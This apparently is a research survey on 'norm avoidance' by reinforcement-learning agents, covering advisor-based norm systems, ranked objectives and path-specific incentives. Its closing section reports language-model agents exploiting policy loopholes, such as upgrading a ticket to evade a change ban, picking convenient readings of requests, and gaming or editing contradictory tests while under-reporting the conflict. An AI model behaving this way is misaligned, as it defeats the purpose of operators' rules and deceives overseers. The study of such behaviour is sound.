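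Sharing meets these conditions in Case 4 because it is the best way to reach the goal of sharing, involves no violation, and leaves the agent able to comply fully afterwards by not buying. The agent therefore has an excuse when it decides whether to buy. Buying and not buying tie on the first two priorities, and buying reaches one more goal, so Lex-O buys.

The excuse doesn't permit every violation. In Case 6, the tram at the busy stop gets the excuse by waiting for passengers, which is a listed goal. Its other goal is to make up the delay. It can either speed and reach the next stop on time, or keep to the limit, arrive late and wait there for less time. Both plans do equally well on the goals, so Lex-O compares them on all non-compliance and chooses to keep to the limit, even though speeding brings more reward.

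The conditions have a gap, because each Q-function assumes its own best continuation. Suppose that the ordinary tram in Case 5 can, after lingering, either speed and arrive on time or keep to the limit and arrive late. Lingering meets the condition about the goal because the tram could still speed, and the condition about non-compliance because it could still keep to the limit. The tram can't do both, but it gets the excuse anyway. It then lingers for the extra passengers and speeds to arrive on time, which the method should prevent. Alcaraz's version of Case 5 seems to leave out the option of arriving late, so the problem doesn't appear in his results. If the conditions are read literally, the excuse also outlasts the goal that justified it, since nothing ties it to a particular norm or exception.

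### Results on the six cases

Alcaraz compared the three rankings with a policy that only maximises reward:

| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Blocked road with a detour | Uses the pavement | Uses the pavement | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Smart grid | Violates the norm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4. Smart grid with sharing | Violates the norm | Shares but doesn't buy | Shares but doesn't buy | Correct |
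| 5. Tram | Lingers, then speeds | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | Violates the norm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Correct out of six | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Where a method rated two paths as equally good, Alcaraz reported the worse one, so lucky ties don't inflate the scores.

The reward-only policy is an odd choice of baseline because three of its five failures are ordinary violations, which the norm-guided agent already prevents. A comparison with the norm-guided agent would be more useful, but Alcaraz doesn't report one. Working through the cases by hand suggests that this agent would get Case 1 right and fail Cases 2, 3, 5 and 6, each time by using an exception that earns more reward than compliance. In Case 4 it would behave correctly if sharing earned enough reward, and otherwise it would use less electricity without sharing any. It would therefore get one or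 two of the six cases right, so most of Lex's advantage does come from tracking who caused the exception.

The difference between Lex-C and Lex-O depends only on Case 4. Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees with his verdict on that case. If the correct behaviour is to share and not buy, Lex-C scores six, while Lex and Lex-O each score five.

The score of six out of six shows only that the rankings can express Alcaraz's judgements, because he designed the cases around the same factors as his definition of norm avoidance, decided what counted as correct, and built the rankings to match. It doesn't show that an agent would learn the right behaviour in a larger world. The test cases leave out the taxi that waited for evening, and every action in them has a single certain outcome. Alcaraz notes that the correct path may be different when outcomes are random.

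Learning with ranked objectives is difficult. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for ranked objectives were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some had practical problems such as failing to reach the goal state.

### Removing the reason to create an exception

Lex lets an agent create an exception but not use it. A designer could instead leave the exception usable and train the agent to have no reason to create it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method of this kind. They were concerned with systems such as content recommenders, which can earn more clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable.

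The method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over some part of the world if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that part, to its reward. For the taxi, one such chain leads from waiting to being late, then to permitted speeding, then to a higher reward. A path-specific objective cuts the chain at the first arrow. The program evaluates each action as if the protected part of the world, which Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate state, stayed as it would have been under some default behaviour. Everything else responds to the action as usual.

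Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which runs beside a river. Taking the long path earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10 if it is clear, and the agent can clear it by pushing the person into the river.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and plans as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, pushing achieves nothing and the short path is worth 0, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

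Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of the path-specific agent that chose randomly 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. This version used the short path and earned 1.43 points on average. When they scored the agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which neither had seen in training, this version averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent averaged −1.

This approach addresses motives without having to detect them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain from controlling something. Even if a designer cannot find out why a taxi is waiting, they can ensure that waiting brings it no reward through the exception.

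For norm avoidance, the delicate state would be the condition of the exception, such as the taxi's lateness. If the program holds lateness at "not late" while the taxi plans its route, speeding counts as a violation on every plan. In the earlier reconstruction of the taxi's world, without discounting, driving slowly is worth 136 points whether the taxi collects the passenger at once or waits until evening. Before this change, waiting and speeding was worth 140.5. The taxi therefore no longer has a reason to wait, and any discounting would give it a reason to leave at once.

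### How path-specific agents would handle the six cases

Nobody appears to have tried this on Alcaraz's cases, but we can infer the likely results from the definitions. A norm-guided agent that plans as if the exception's condition will stay as it is now would drive on the pavement in Case 1, because the road is already blocked. In Case 3 it would use its optimal amount of electricity, because using less would no longer seem to permit a purchase. In Case 4 it would share if sharing earned a reward, and would then buy. All three results match Alcaraz's verdicts.

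It would fail Case 2 because it has no preference for complying when an exception already applies. It would also fail Case 6, where it would wait for passengers and then speed. The outcome in Case 5 depends on the rewards. If the extra passengers alone made lingering worthwhile, the tram would linger for them, become late as a side effect, and then speed. Ranking goals and compliance above reward, as Lex-C does, would correct Cases 2 and 6.

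Side effects are the main weakness of the approach. Farquhar and colleagues write that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change the state is unlikely to cause harm. In their simulation of a recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate made them drift more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. A tram line where ordinary service often causes delays would be unstable in the same way, and its trams would often speed.

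Path-specific objectives can also remove honest influence that an agent needs in order to learn. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method on two small games in which one player sends a signal to another. In the first, a weak player could pretend to be strong to avoid an attack, and a path-specific objective made it honest. In the second, the sender could gain only by influencing the other player's bet, honestly or not. The path-specific objective removed all of this influence from training, so the sender learned nothing. A different method, which checked each policy for deception and kept the best one that passed, found the best honest policy in both games, but it had to test every possible situation.

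A tow truck would have the same difficulty with the pavement norm, because its job is to clear blocked roads and the exception applies when the road is blocked. If the designer removes the truck's incentive to influence whether roads are blocked, the truck loses its reason to clear them as well as its reason to block them.

### What the designer would have to supply

The designer first has to decide which facts are delicate. Every exception adds at least one. The tow truck example shows that a fact that is delicate for one agent can be another agent's entire task. The program must also be able to observe these facts, which is easy for lateness and harder for something like a patient's wishes.

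It then needs a default for each of them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trustworthy policy, for example a driver who goes straight to each passenger, and use the resulting lateness as the default. If that is too difficult, the designer can write a rule for how the fact normally changes or hold the fact at its present value. The default must not depend on the action being evaluated, because that would bring the incentive back.

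An older approach instead has the agent treat the probability of an event as fixed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe ways to let rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to change its probability. One such method, causal indifference, has an agent prepare for a possible shutdown instruction while disregarding its own influence on whether the instruction comes. *Human Control* (2023) classifies this as a special case of a path-specific objective. A taxi trained this way might plan for a 10% chance of being late, whatever it did.

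The designer could also shorten the agent's time horizon. In *MONA* (2025), the agent maximises only the reward and an overseer's approval for its current step, and provably has no control incentive over later states. A taxi like this would gain nothing now from being late this evening. It might still wait if the overseer approved of waiting, so the overseer would have to recognise the loophole.

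Experiments alone cannot measure path-specific effects that extend over more than one step, because nobody can observe the same taxi both waiting and not waiting. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute them in simulation. This would be fairly simple in the taxi's grid, because lateness affects only whether the advisor counts speeding as a violation, not how the taxi moves or what it earns. After each step, the program could query the advisor twice, once as if the taxi were late and once as if it were not, and keep separate Q-functions for the two cases. The values for an on-time taxi would then exclude anything it could gain by becoming late.

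## Designing the advisor's judgements and signals

All of these remedies accept the advisor's verdicts. If the advisor reports that an exception applies, the program works out afterwards whether the agent was responsible. A designer could instead change how the advisor decides, so that an exception no longer counts when the agent deliberately caused it. The advisor could also report more than whether a violation occurred.

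### Two earlier systems

Alcaraz calls his system π-NoCCHIO, after Pinocchio. The learning agent is the puppet, which will do anything for a reward, and the advisor is Jiminy Cricket. The design combines Neufeld's norm-guided agent with two older systems for judging behaviour, Jiminy and AJAR.

Jiminy, by Liao and colleagues, represents stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, by the arguments they would make. Before the agent acts, the system uses these arguments to work out which actions the agent has a right to take. Alcaraz objects that the machine has to do heavy computation while it operates, and that anyone with access to it can read or alter the stakeholders' arguments. Alcaraz adds that the system decides in advance, so it can't learn from the consequences of the actions it approves.

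AJAR, which Alcaraz and colleagues developed earlier for machine ethics, judges the agent after it acts. It has one judge for each moral value, and a program merges their verdicts into the agent's reward. A designer can add or remove a judge without changing anything else. But the merging formula is somewhat arbitrary, and because each value has only one judge, different views of that value are never weighed against each other. π-NoCCHIO combines the competing stakeholders of Jiminy with AJAR's method of judging the agent after it acts.

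### How the advisor decides

After each step, the advisor checks every norm in turn:

1. It reads facts from the state the agent has reached, for example that the taxi has stopped and is on a road.
2. Each stakeholder's model turns these facts into arguments. Law enforcement's model, for instance, has a rule that a car park within 40 metres with at least 10 free spaces counts as a parking spot nearby.
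3. The advisor pools the arguments, along with a list of which ones attack which. The norm is itself an argument, and it takes part if its condition holds.
4. The advisor works out which arguments survive. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the advisor reports −1. Otherwise it reports 0.

The advisor finds the surviving arguments by accepting every argument that has no attacker and rejecting any that an accepted argument attacks. It then ignores the rejected arguments and repeats until nothing changes.

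Alcaraz works through the example of a taxi stopped on a city road at 16:23, during its working hours, beside an almost empty car park.

| Argument | Stakeholder | Attacks | Applies here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the road is forbidden | both | nothing | yes | survives |
| The vehicle is a taxi | taxi company | the ban | yes | rejected |
| The taxi is not in service | taxi company | the taxi exception | no | absent |
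| There is a parking spot nearby | law enforcement | the taxi exception | yes | survives |
| This is a high-speed road | law enforcement | the taxi exception | no | absent |

Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the advisor accepts it and rejects the taxi exception. The exception was the only attack on the ban, so the advisor accepts the ban and reports a violation because the taxi has stopped. If the car park had only nine free spaces, the argument about parking would be absent, the exception would defeat the ban, and the taxi would be allowed to stop where it is.

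When two arguments attack each other, the advisor drops the attack from the stakeholder the designer ranked lower. The ranking can't settle every dispute, such as when the highest-ranked stakeholder put forward both arguments. If a norm's status remains undecided, the advisor treats the norm as not binding and reports 0. This default gives an agent another kind of situation to look for, since it can do what the norm forbids wherever the stakeholders' arguments leave the norm undecided. A designer worried about avoidance could reverse the default, but the advisor would then enforce norms where the stakeholders may have wanted an exception.

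The method is fast. Alcaraz reports that finding the survivors among 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average on a laptop. At that speed, two million training steps would take about three and a half hours per norm, but the taxi's norms involve at most four arguments each, so the actual time should be much shorter.

### Adding an argument about the cause

In the taxi simulation, the ban on speeding has one exception, the argument "late", which the advisor creates whenever the taxi carries a passenger in the evening. Law enforcement has a counterargument, "no exception", which attacks "late" in cities. The taxi that waited for evening could speed without a violation, so this counterargument evidently wasn't present in the grid.

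Neither argument depends on why the taxi is late, which makes avoidance possible. The argument "late" defeats the ban whether a closed road held the taxi up or the taxi drove around until evening.

The parking example suggests a repair that Alcaraz does not propose and that nobody appears to have tested. Law enforcement's model could include another argument, "the delay was chosen", that attacks "late". If a taxi has waited on purpose, nothing attacks the new argument, so the advisor accepts it and rejects "late". The ban then still applies, and driving fast is a violation. If a closed road caused the delay, the new argument is absent and the taxi may speed as before.

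A norm-guided agent would then gain nothing from waiting. The repair also has an advantage over the Lex methods, which rank self-caused non-compliance separately. If a taxi waited and then sped, the violations would be on its record, where a person checking the system could find them.

The advisor has difficulty telling whether a delay was deliberate, because it reads its facts only from the state the taxi has reached. That state consists of the taxi's position, the items left on the map, whether a passenger is on board, and a coarse clock. Two taxis in the same cell on the same evening can have identical states even though only one waited on purpose. Alcaraz likes this arrangement because the stakeholders' models can be used to judge what happened without arguments about probabilities, but it leaves out all earlier events.

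The designer therefore has to add a memory. One option is an automaton like the one in a restraining bolt, which could record that a passenger was within reach during the day and the taxi drove away. This record would be part of the state, so both the advisor and the agent could use it.

Another option is to use the responsibility marker from the Lex methods, but this is circular. The program sets the marker when the agent takes an action that makes the norm's defeat more likely. With the repair in place, a chosen delay no longer defeats the norm, so waiting would not make defeat more likely and the program would stop setting the marker. The argument "the delay was chosen" would then disappear, and the exception would come back. To avoid this, the program would have to learn how each action affects the chance of the argument "late" appearing, whether or not that argument survives, and freeze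 those estimates before training the agent on the repaired norm. The repair would also inherit the marker's mistakes, such as treating a taxi as responsible for a delay caused by an accident.

It may be easier to reverse the burden of proof. Rules in Alcaraz's system can test for a missing fact, as the argument "not in service" does, so law enforcement's model could attack "late" unless an outside cause is on record. A traffic centre's reports of accidents and closed roads would supply the facts, and nobody would need evidence about the taxi's choices. Van der Torre similarly proposes that people who know only that a cottage has a fence should assume a violation. However, a taxi with a genuine but unrecorded delay would lose its exception.

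Stakeholders can also add excuses. In the electricity example, a household uses less than its optimal amount and then wants to buy from the grid. The argument "the low consumption was chosen" would block the purchase, and "the household shared its electricity" would attack that argument and allow the purchase again. For the tram at the busy stop, the designer would leave out any such excuse, so speeding would stay forbidden. Both results match Alcaraz's verdicts. Lex-O gives the same results from one general rule and a list of goals, whereas here someone has to write the arguments for each exception by hand.

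### Can careful writing close the loopholes?

Even if a missing argument caused the trouble, writing the norm more carefully may not be enough to prevent such problems. Alcaraz doesn't address this point directly, but he gives two reasons to doubt that care would suffice. The best behaviour under a formally defined norm is hard to predict, and avoidance can go unnoticed in training and appear only after deployment.

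The taxi example gives some support to both sides. The taxi's violation count and score were perfect, so nobody would have found the flaw from those figures alone. But a careful reader could have found it in the rules, which count every taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, however promptly it has driven.

Alcaraz uses a better definition in his worked example, where a customer is late if the taxi can't reach the destination by a target time. If the clock starts when the passenger gets in, an empty taxi gains nothing by waiting for evening, but it can gain by delaying once the passenger is on board. Suppose the nine-move journey in the earlier reconstruction of the grid has a target of exactly nine moves. If the taxi starts with one slow move in the wrong direction, it is ten moves from the destination with eight moves left. The customer is then late, so the taxi can make the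 remaining ten moves fast. It loses 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 points, compared with 9 for driving straight there at the legal speed.

The detour delays the delivery by only two steps, so even with a discount factor of 0.99 the taxi comes out about 1 point ahead, whereas waiting nine steps for evening would have lost it about 7 points. On these figures, the more sensible definition makes avoidance more rewarding for this agent. The designer could build spare time into the target so that the taxi would have to waste more moves before it counted as late, but taxis with short genuine delays would then lose the exception too.

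Careful rewriting has worked for ordinary violations. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested a "vegetarian" Pac-Man that was allowed to eat only one of the two kinds of ghost. They used the supervisor's log of game events to identify additional norms, and Pac-Man complied fully once these were in force.

The log helped because it recorded violations. An agent that avoids a norm commits none, so a log of violations from the waiting taxi would be empty. Designers who rely on writing norms carefully would need to log every use of an exception and examine how it arose. That is practical for a few norms in a small world, but much harder for a fleet of vehicles that use exceptions thousands of times a day.

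### What the signal leaves out

In the simplest version of π-NoCCHIO, the advisor adds up its verdicts and sends the agent one number. If a taxi stops on the road and speeds during a trip, the number shows two violations but not which norms the taxi broke. If the advisor sends a separate signal for each norm, the designer can rank the norms so that no number of small violations outweighs a serious one. If the norms have weights, enough small violations can outweigh a serious one.

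None of this helps with avoidance, because a violation signal of 0 can mean that the agent obeyed the norm, that it used an exception, or that the norm was not activated. The separate compliance and defeat signals in the Lex methods show when an agent uses an exception, but they have the same values when a norm is not activated as when it binds and the agent obeys it. A third signal, A, could be 1 when a norm is activated and 0 otherwise. Alcaraz's design doesn't include this signal, but his advisor already has the necessary information, since it includes a norm among the arguments only when the norm's condition holds.

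| Situation | Violation | Compliance | Defeat | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm not activated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent obeys a binding norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent obeys despite an exception | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent uses an exception | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent violates the norm | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The activation signal would reveal the care robot that stays out of the bedrooms so that it never has to help a fallen patient. Its violation, compliance and defeat signals are all perfect, but its norm is never activated. The activation signal is more useful as a record to compare with that of a robot trained without the norm than as a training objective. An agent trained to maximise or minimise it would again have an incentive to seek out fallen patients or to stay away from them.

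It would also help if the advisor reported which exception defeated a norm. Suppose drivers may exceed the speed limit when they are late or overtaking, and every route includes a slow bus the taxi has to overtake. The overtaking exception will then defeat the ban on speeding at some point, whatever the taxi does. Every action before the taxi reaches the bus has the same estimated chance of defeat, so a taxi that dawdles to become late is not responsible in Alcaraz's sense. If the advisor reported the two exceptions separately, the estimates for overtaking would still be equal, but those for lateness would show that dawdling made defeat more likely.

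More detailed signals make training slower. In the Lex methods, the taxi's three norms already need nine Q-functions for violations, compliance and defeat. Separate signals for every exception would add more, and the agent would need enough experience to learn each one accurately.

### Letting an operator override a norm

Alcaraz's system also lets a human operator overrule the advisor. The operator can choose one of three settings for each norm. "On" makes the norm bind in the next step even if an exception would apply, "off" makes it count as defeated, and "none" leaves the decision to the stakeholders' arguments. The agent receives the setting as part of its state before it acts. During training, a program changes the settings at random so that the agent learns to respond to them.

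An attacker who breaks into the system could also use an override to switch norms off. Alcaraz suggests dividing the norms into those that an operator may change and a protected set that nobody can change. An operator can't use an override to add a new norm, because the agent would not have learned how to respond to it.

He tested the override in Taxi-C, where the program imposed the speeding norm at random with a probability of 10%, even when the taxi was late. He watched the trained agent and reports that it behaved optimally and complied with the norms, including when the program had imposed the speeding norm. This suggests that an agent can learn to obey a changed setting, at least for one norm in one small grid. He does not report how often the agent succeeded under the override, and he tested only switching a norm on.

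A 10% chance of losing the exception would do little to discourage avoidance, which the test did not address. With Taxi-B's rewards and no discounting, waiting until evening earns up to 4.5 extra points from nine fast moves. If each move has an independent 10% chance of being subject to the speed limit, the expected gain falls only to 4.05 points.

An operator who notices a taxi circling could switch the speeding norm on for the rest of its trip. The taxi would then drive slowly, but the passenger would already have waited. The taxi would also circle again the next day, because it learned the value of waiting during training. To remove the incentive, the operator would have to impose the norm after every chosen delay while the agent was still learning. The argument "the delay was chosen" would do this automatically.

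The "off" setting could even create a new exception that the agent can bring about. If operators tend to lift the speed limit for taxis that are far behind schedule, an agent that continues to learn after deployment could learn that falling behind increases its reward. It doesn't learn this from random settings in training, because its actions don't affect them, but real operators respond to what they see.

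### Filtering actions before the agent chooses

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a supervisor that removes forbidden moves from Pac-Man's choices before the agent acts. It sits between the part of the program that identifies the current state and the trained policy, which picks the best of the remaining actions. If every action would break a norm, a "lesser evil" procedure scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. In Pac-Man, the supervisor treated any move that could lead to eating a forbidden ghost as a violation.

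Such a filter can be very effective one step at a time, but the policy behind it learned to maximise reward without any norms. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that plans a route across a private road. When the car reaches the road, the supervisor forbids it to continue, so it has to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, turning back is illegal too. The car is then in a normative deadlock, where every available action violates a norm. It could have avoided the deadlock by choosing another route at the start.

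According to Neufeld, when the supervisor controlled Pac-Man in the earlier full-size maze, the remaining violations all happened in deadlocks. In a smaller maze, the supervisor also sharply reduced the agent's win rate and average score. In 2022, Neufeld therefore used the same supervisor as the judge in norm-guided reinforcement learning, which lets the agent plan around the norms. Agents that trained with the judge and then also used the filter faced fewer situations where a violation was inevitable, and they scored considerably better.

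However, foresight also makes norm avoidance possible. A taxi trained without norms has no reason to wait for evening, so if a designer then adds a filter, it collects its passenger at once and drives slowly. Adding a filter only after training thus removes one motive for creating exceptions, but the agent may blunder into deadlocks. It also doesn't stop an agent that is rewarded for being in the exempted situation anyway, such as a Pac-Man that chases orange ghosts for points.

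### Choosing between violations

Training with a judge doesn't remove every deadlock, because some are unavoidable. Neufeld gives the example of the merchant from the restraining-bolt tests. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area, which breaks one norm, but it can obey a second by handing over its goods if bandits attack.

An agent trained with the 2022 method took the right route but fought the bandits. Fighting broke both norms and handing over the goods broke only one, but the judge gave the same penalty for any step with a violation. The agent therefore chose the action with the higher reward, which was to fight and keep its goods.

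With Neufeld's solution, violation counting, the agent still starts with the actions that have the best Q_V, but it now keeps only those that break the fewest norms in the current step before comparing rewards. With this change, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and stayed out of the second.

In another version of the map, avoiding the second dangerous area forced the merchant through two more later. The trained agent deliberately entered the second area and so committed fewer violations overall. A filter would have blocked that step because a compliant alternative was available, and the merchant would have broken the norm twice instead of once.

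The count applies only to the present step, while Q_V adds up the steps that contain a violation. Ignoring discounting, the agent would therefore choose a plan with one step that breaks three norms over a plan with two steps that each break one. Alcaraz's simple advisor avoids this when the program adds up its signals over time, because the advisor sends −3 for the step that breaks three norms.

Neufeld also made the judge much faster. The verdict depends only on the facts in the current state and the chosen action, so a program can work out the verdict for every combination in advance and store the results in a table. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant. Training for 500 games then took about 3 milliseconds instead of 733. The same shortcut would work for an argument such as "the delay was chosen" if the state includes the necessary fact about the past. But every extra yes-or-no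 fact the norms use doubles the number of combinations, so a table that covers the history of many exceptions would soon become too large.

### Removing the advisor after training

After training, the agent can act on its Q-functions alone. Alcaraz recommends removing the stakeholders' models from the deployed system because they may contain private information. Removing them also addresses his worry that, in Jiminy, anyone with access to the machine could change the models. If the agent causes an accident, investigators could reconnect the models and check which norms applied at the time. He compares this to the police needing a warrant to search a house.

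Removing the advisor makes violations harder to notice and explain. The Q-functions retain an estimate of future violations but not the arguments behind it, so they don't show why the agent predicts a violation or which exception it is relying on. As a compromise, Neufeld proposes keeping the advisor off until the agent takes an action with a violation count above zero. The advisor then runs for that state and reports the norms, the available actions and which of those actions would have broken the fewest norms.

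Avoidance would never trigger such a report. A better trigger would be any action that a norm forbids but an exception permits, which separate signals for compliance and defeat can identify. The report would also have to include the steps that led up to that action. If investigators reconnected the stakeholders' models and showed them only the moment when the taxi was speeding, the advisor would find that the taxi was late and report no violation.

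## Evidence from language-model agents

Nobody appears to have tested Alcaraz's remedies on a language model, and Neufeld and colleagues tested their neural-network restraining bolts only in Pac-Man. Language models now work as agents that use software tools to book flights and edit code, and the companies that run them give them norms to follow. Unlike the simulated taxi, these agents receive their norms in ordinary prose, and most of their training happens before they encounter a given norm. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a model encountered a loophole or a task it could not complete honestly.

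### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, describes the closest case. In one test, τ²-bench, the model plays a customer-service worker who must follow an airline's written policy. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. Claude worked out that it could upgrade a passenger, change the flight, and then downgrade the ticket again if necessary. It wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!"

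Upgrading a ticket to get around the ban has the structure of norm avoidance, because the agent itself makes the ban stop applying and then does what the ban was meant to prevent. (Strictly, the upgrade stops the ban from being activated and doesn't create an exception, but an airline could write the same policy either way.) Alcaraz's smart-grid cases suggest that the agent should refuse if the passenger wants only a different flight, since the upgrade then serves no other goal, as in Case 3. If the passenger also wants the better seat, the situation resembles Case 4 and the change is legitimate, but a passenger who downgrades straight afterwards evidently didn't want the seat.

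Reward within the test can't explain the workaround, because the graders expected a refusal and marked Claude down for not refusing. Anthropic suggests that empathy drove the behaviour, since Claude called one bereaved passenger's situation "heartbreaking" in its reasoning. But training that rewards a model for doing what users ask could produce the same workaround, and the written reasoning isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

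Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happened, but it reports that the workaround disappeared after it reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, direct or indirect. This is some evidence that careful wording can help, although someone had to notice the loophole first.

Whether the workaround defeats the policy's purpose is also debatable, because an airline may be happy to sell flexibility for the price of an upgrade. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same policy and found both readings defensible, since the text doesn't specify whether a passenger may take the two steps in sequence. The test's maintainers later wrote answers that allow the workaround in one task and refuse it in another, though both tasks depend on this point. Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 explored workarounds most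 often, and Kimi was the most likely to refuse them.

τ²-bench also includes a shop, whose policy had two gaps that no agent could use. Once an agent changes an order there, the order's status changes too, and the software rejects any further change. An airline could copy this by blocking flight changes on every ticket that began as basic economy. Nobody would have to judge motives, but passengers who upgraded because they wanted the seat would lose out. Cao cautions that the shop's policy is simpler as well as better enforced, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two closed the gaps.

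### Choosing the convenient reading

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a vague request. In their simplest experiment, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". Giving none would break the instructions, and giving exactly one would follow their wording but hardly their intent.

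Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, both models always answered "more than one", so they had understood the request. The price of the object made little difference.

A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on the grouping. In one card game, a player scores 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Suppose the card is heart-shaped and black with an H. The player gets 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both readings and claimed 90 points. The researchers repeated each problem with the scores swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would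 gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more often than the other commercial models, but far from every time.

These models behaved rather like a norm-guided agent, in that they used their own goal to settle whatever the wording left open. But they did not create the loophole, which was already in the request, and their goal came from a prompt instead of a learned reward. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

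### Tests that contradict the task

A coding agent usually counts as successful if its program passes a set of tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. For example, a description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires the function to reject 7. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

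On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a test had one wrong value, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong test value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. This cheating is reward hacking rather than norm avoidance, because the agents broke an explicit instruction and did not use an exception to it. The experiment is still useful for measuring the effect of clearer instructions.

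Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on short coding problems than on larger software projects. On short problems with contradictory tests and loose instructions, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not tailor their code to it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the larger projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

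In some experiments, conflicting instructions may contribute to norm avoidance. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the description. They told the models to follow the description but also said that a task would be accepted only when all its tests passed. An agent in this position resembles Neufeld's car in a normative deadlock, since the agent cannot honestly satisfy both demands.

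In Ozer and Nti's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These last three models identified the conflict between the description and the tests in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time. After Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the description priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. A note that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

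That sentence ranked the instructions in plain English, as a restraining bolt ranks norms. Without it, some of the agents may have guessed that the tests mattered more. A ranking isn't always enough. The agents in ImpossibleBench were already told to put the description first, and many still cheated on large projects. Those models were older and their tasks were much harder, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. A ranking also wouldn't prevent norm avoidance, because norm avoidance breaks no rule.

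### A way to report the conflict

The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the program kept returning the failed tests and prompting them to try again. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human. On the software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on normal tasks.

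In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested the option to report separately from the instructions that accompany it. She used nine programming problems whose tests wrongly reject some correct solutions or contain bad data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. Some runs included a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, and some included a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers.

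| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

If the tool and the policy each removed the same share of hacking with or without the other, using both would leave about 6.2%. The observed figure was 5.3%, so each seems to add to the other's effect. With both in place, six models never hacked, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before and named the real fault in 153 of their 154 reports.

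Gomez's results should be read with caution because the study used only nine problems and left out models that hacked in fewer than 8% of the initial runs. The tool's description also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the results don't separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with ImpossibleBench. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) suggests what can happen when agents have no such option. It finds that agents whose company rules leave no honest answer start to fabricate, for instance by inventing error codes.

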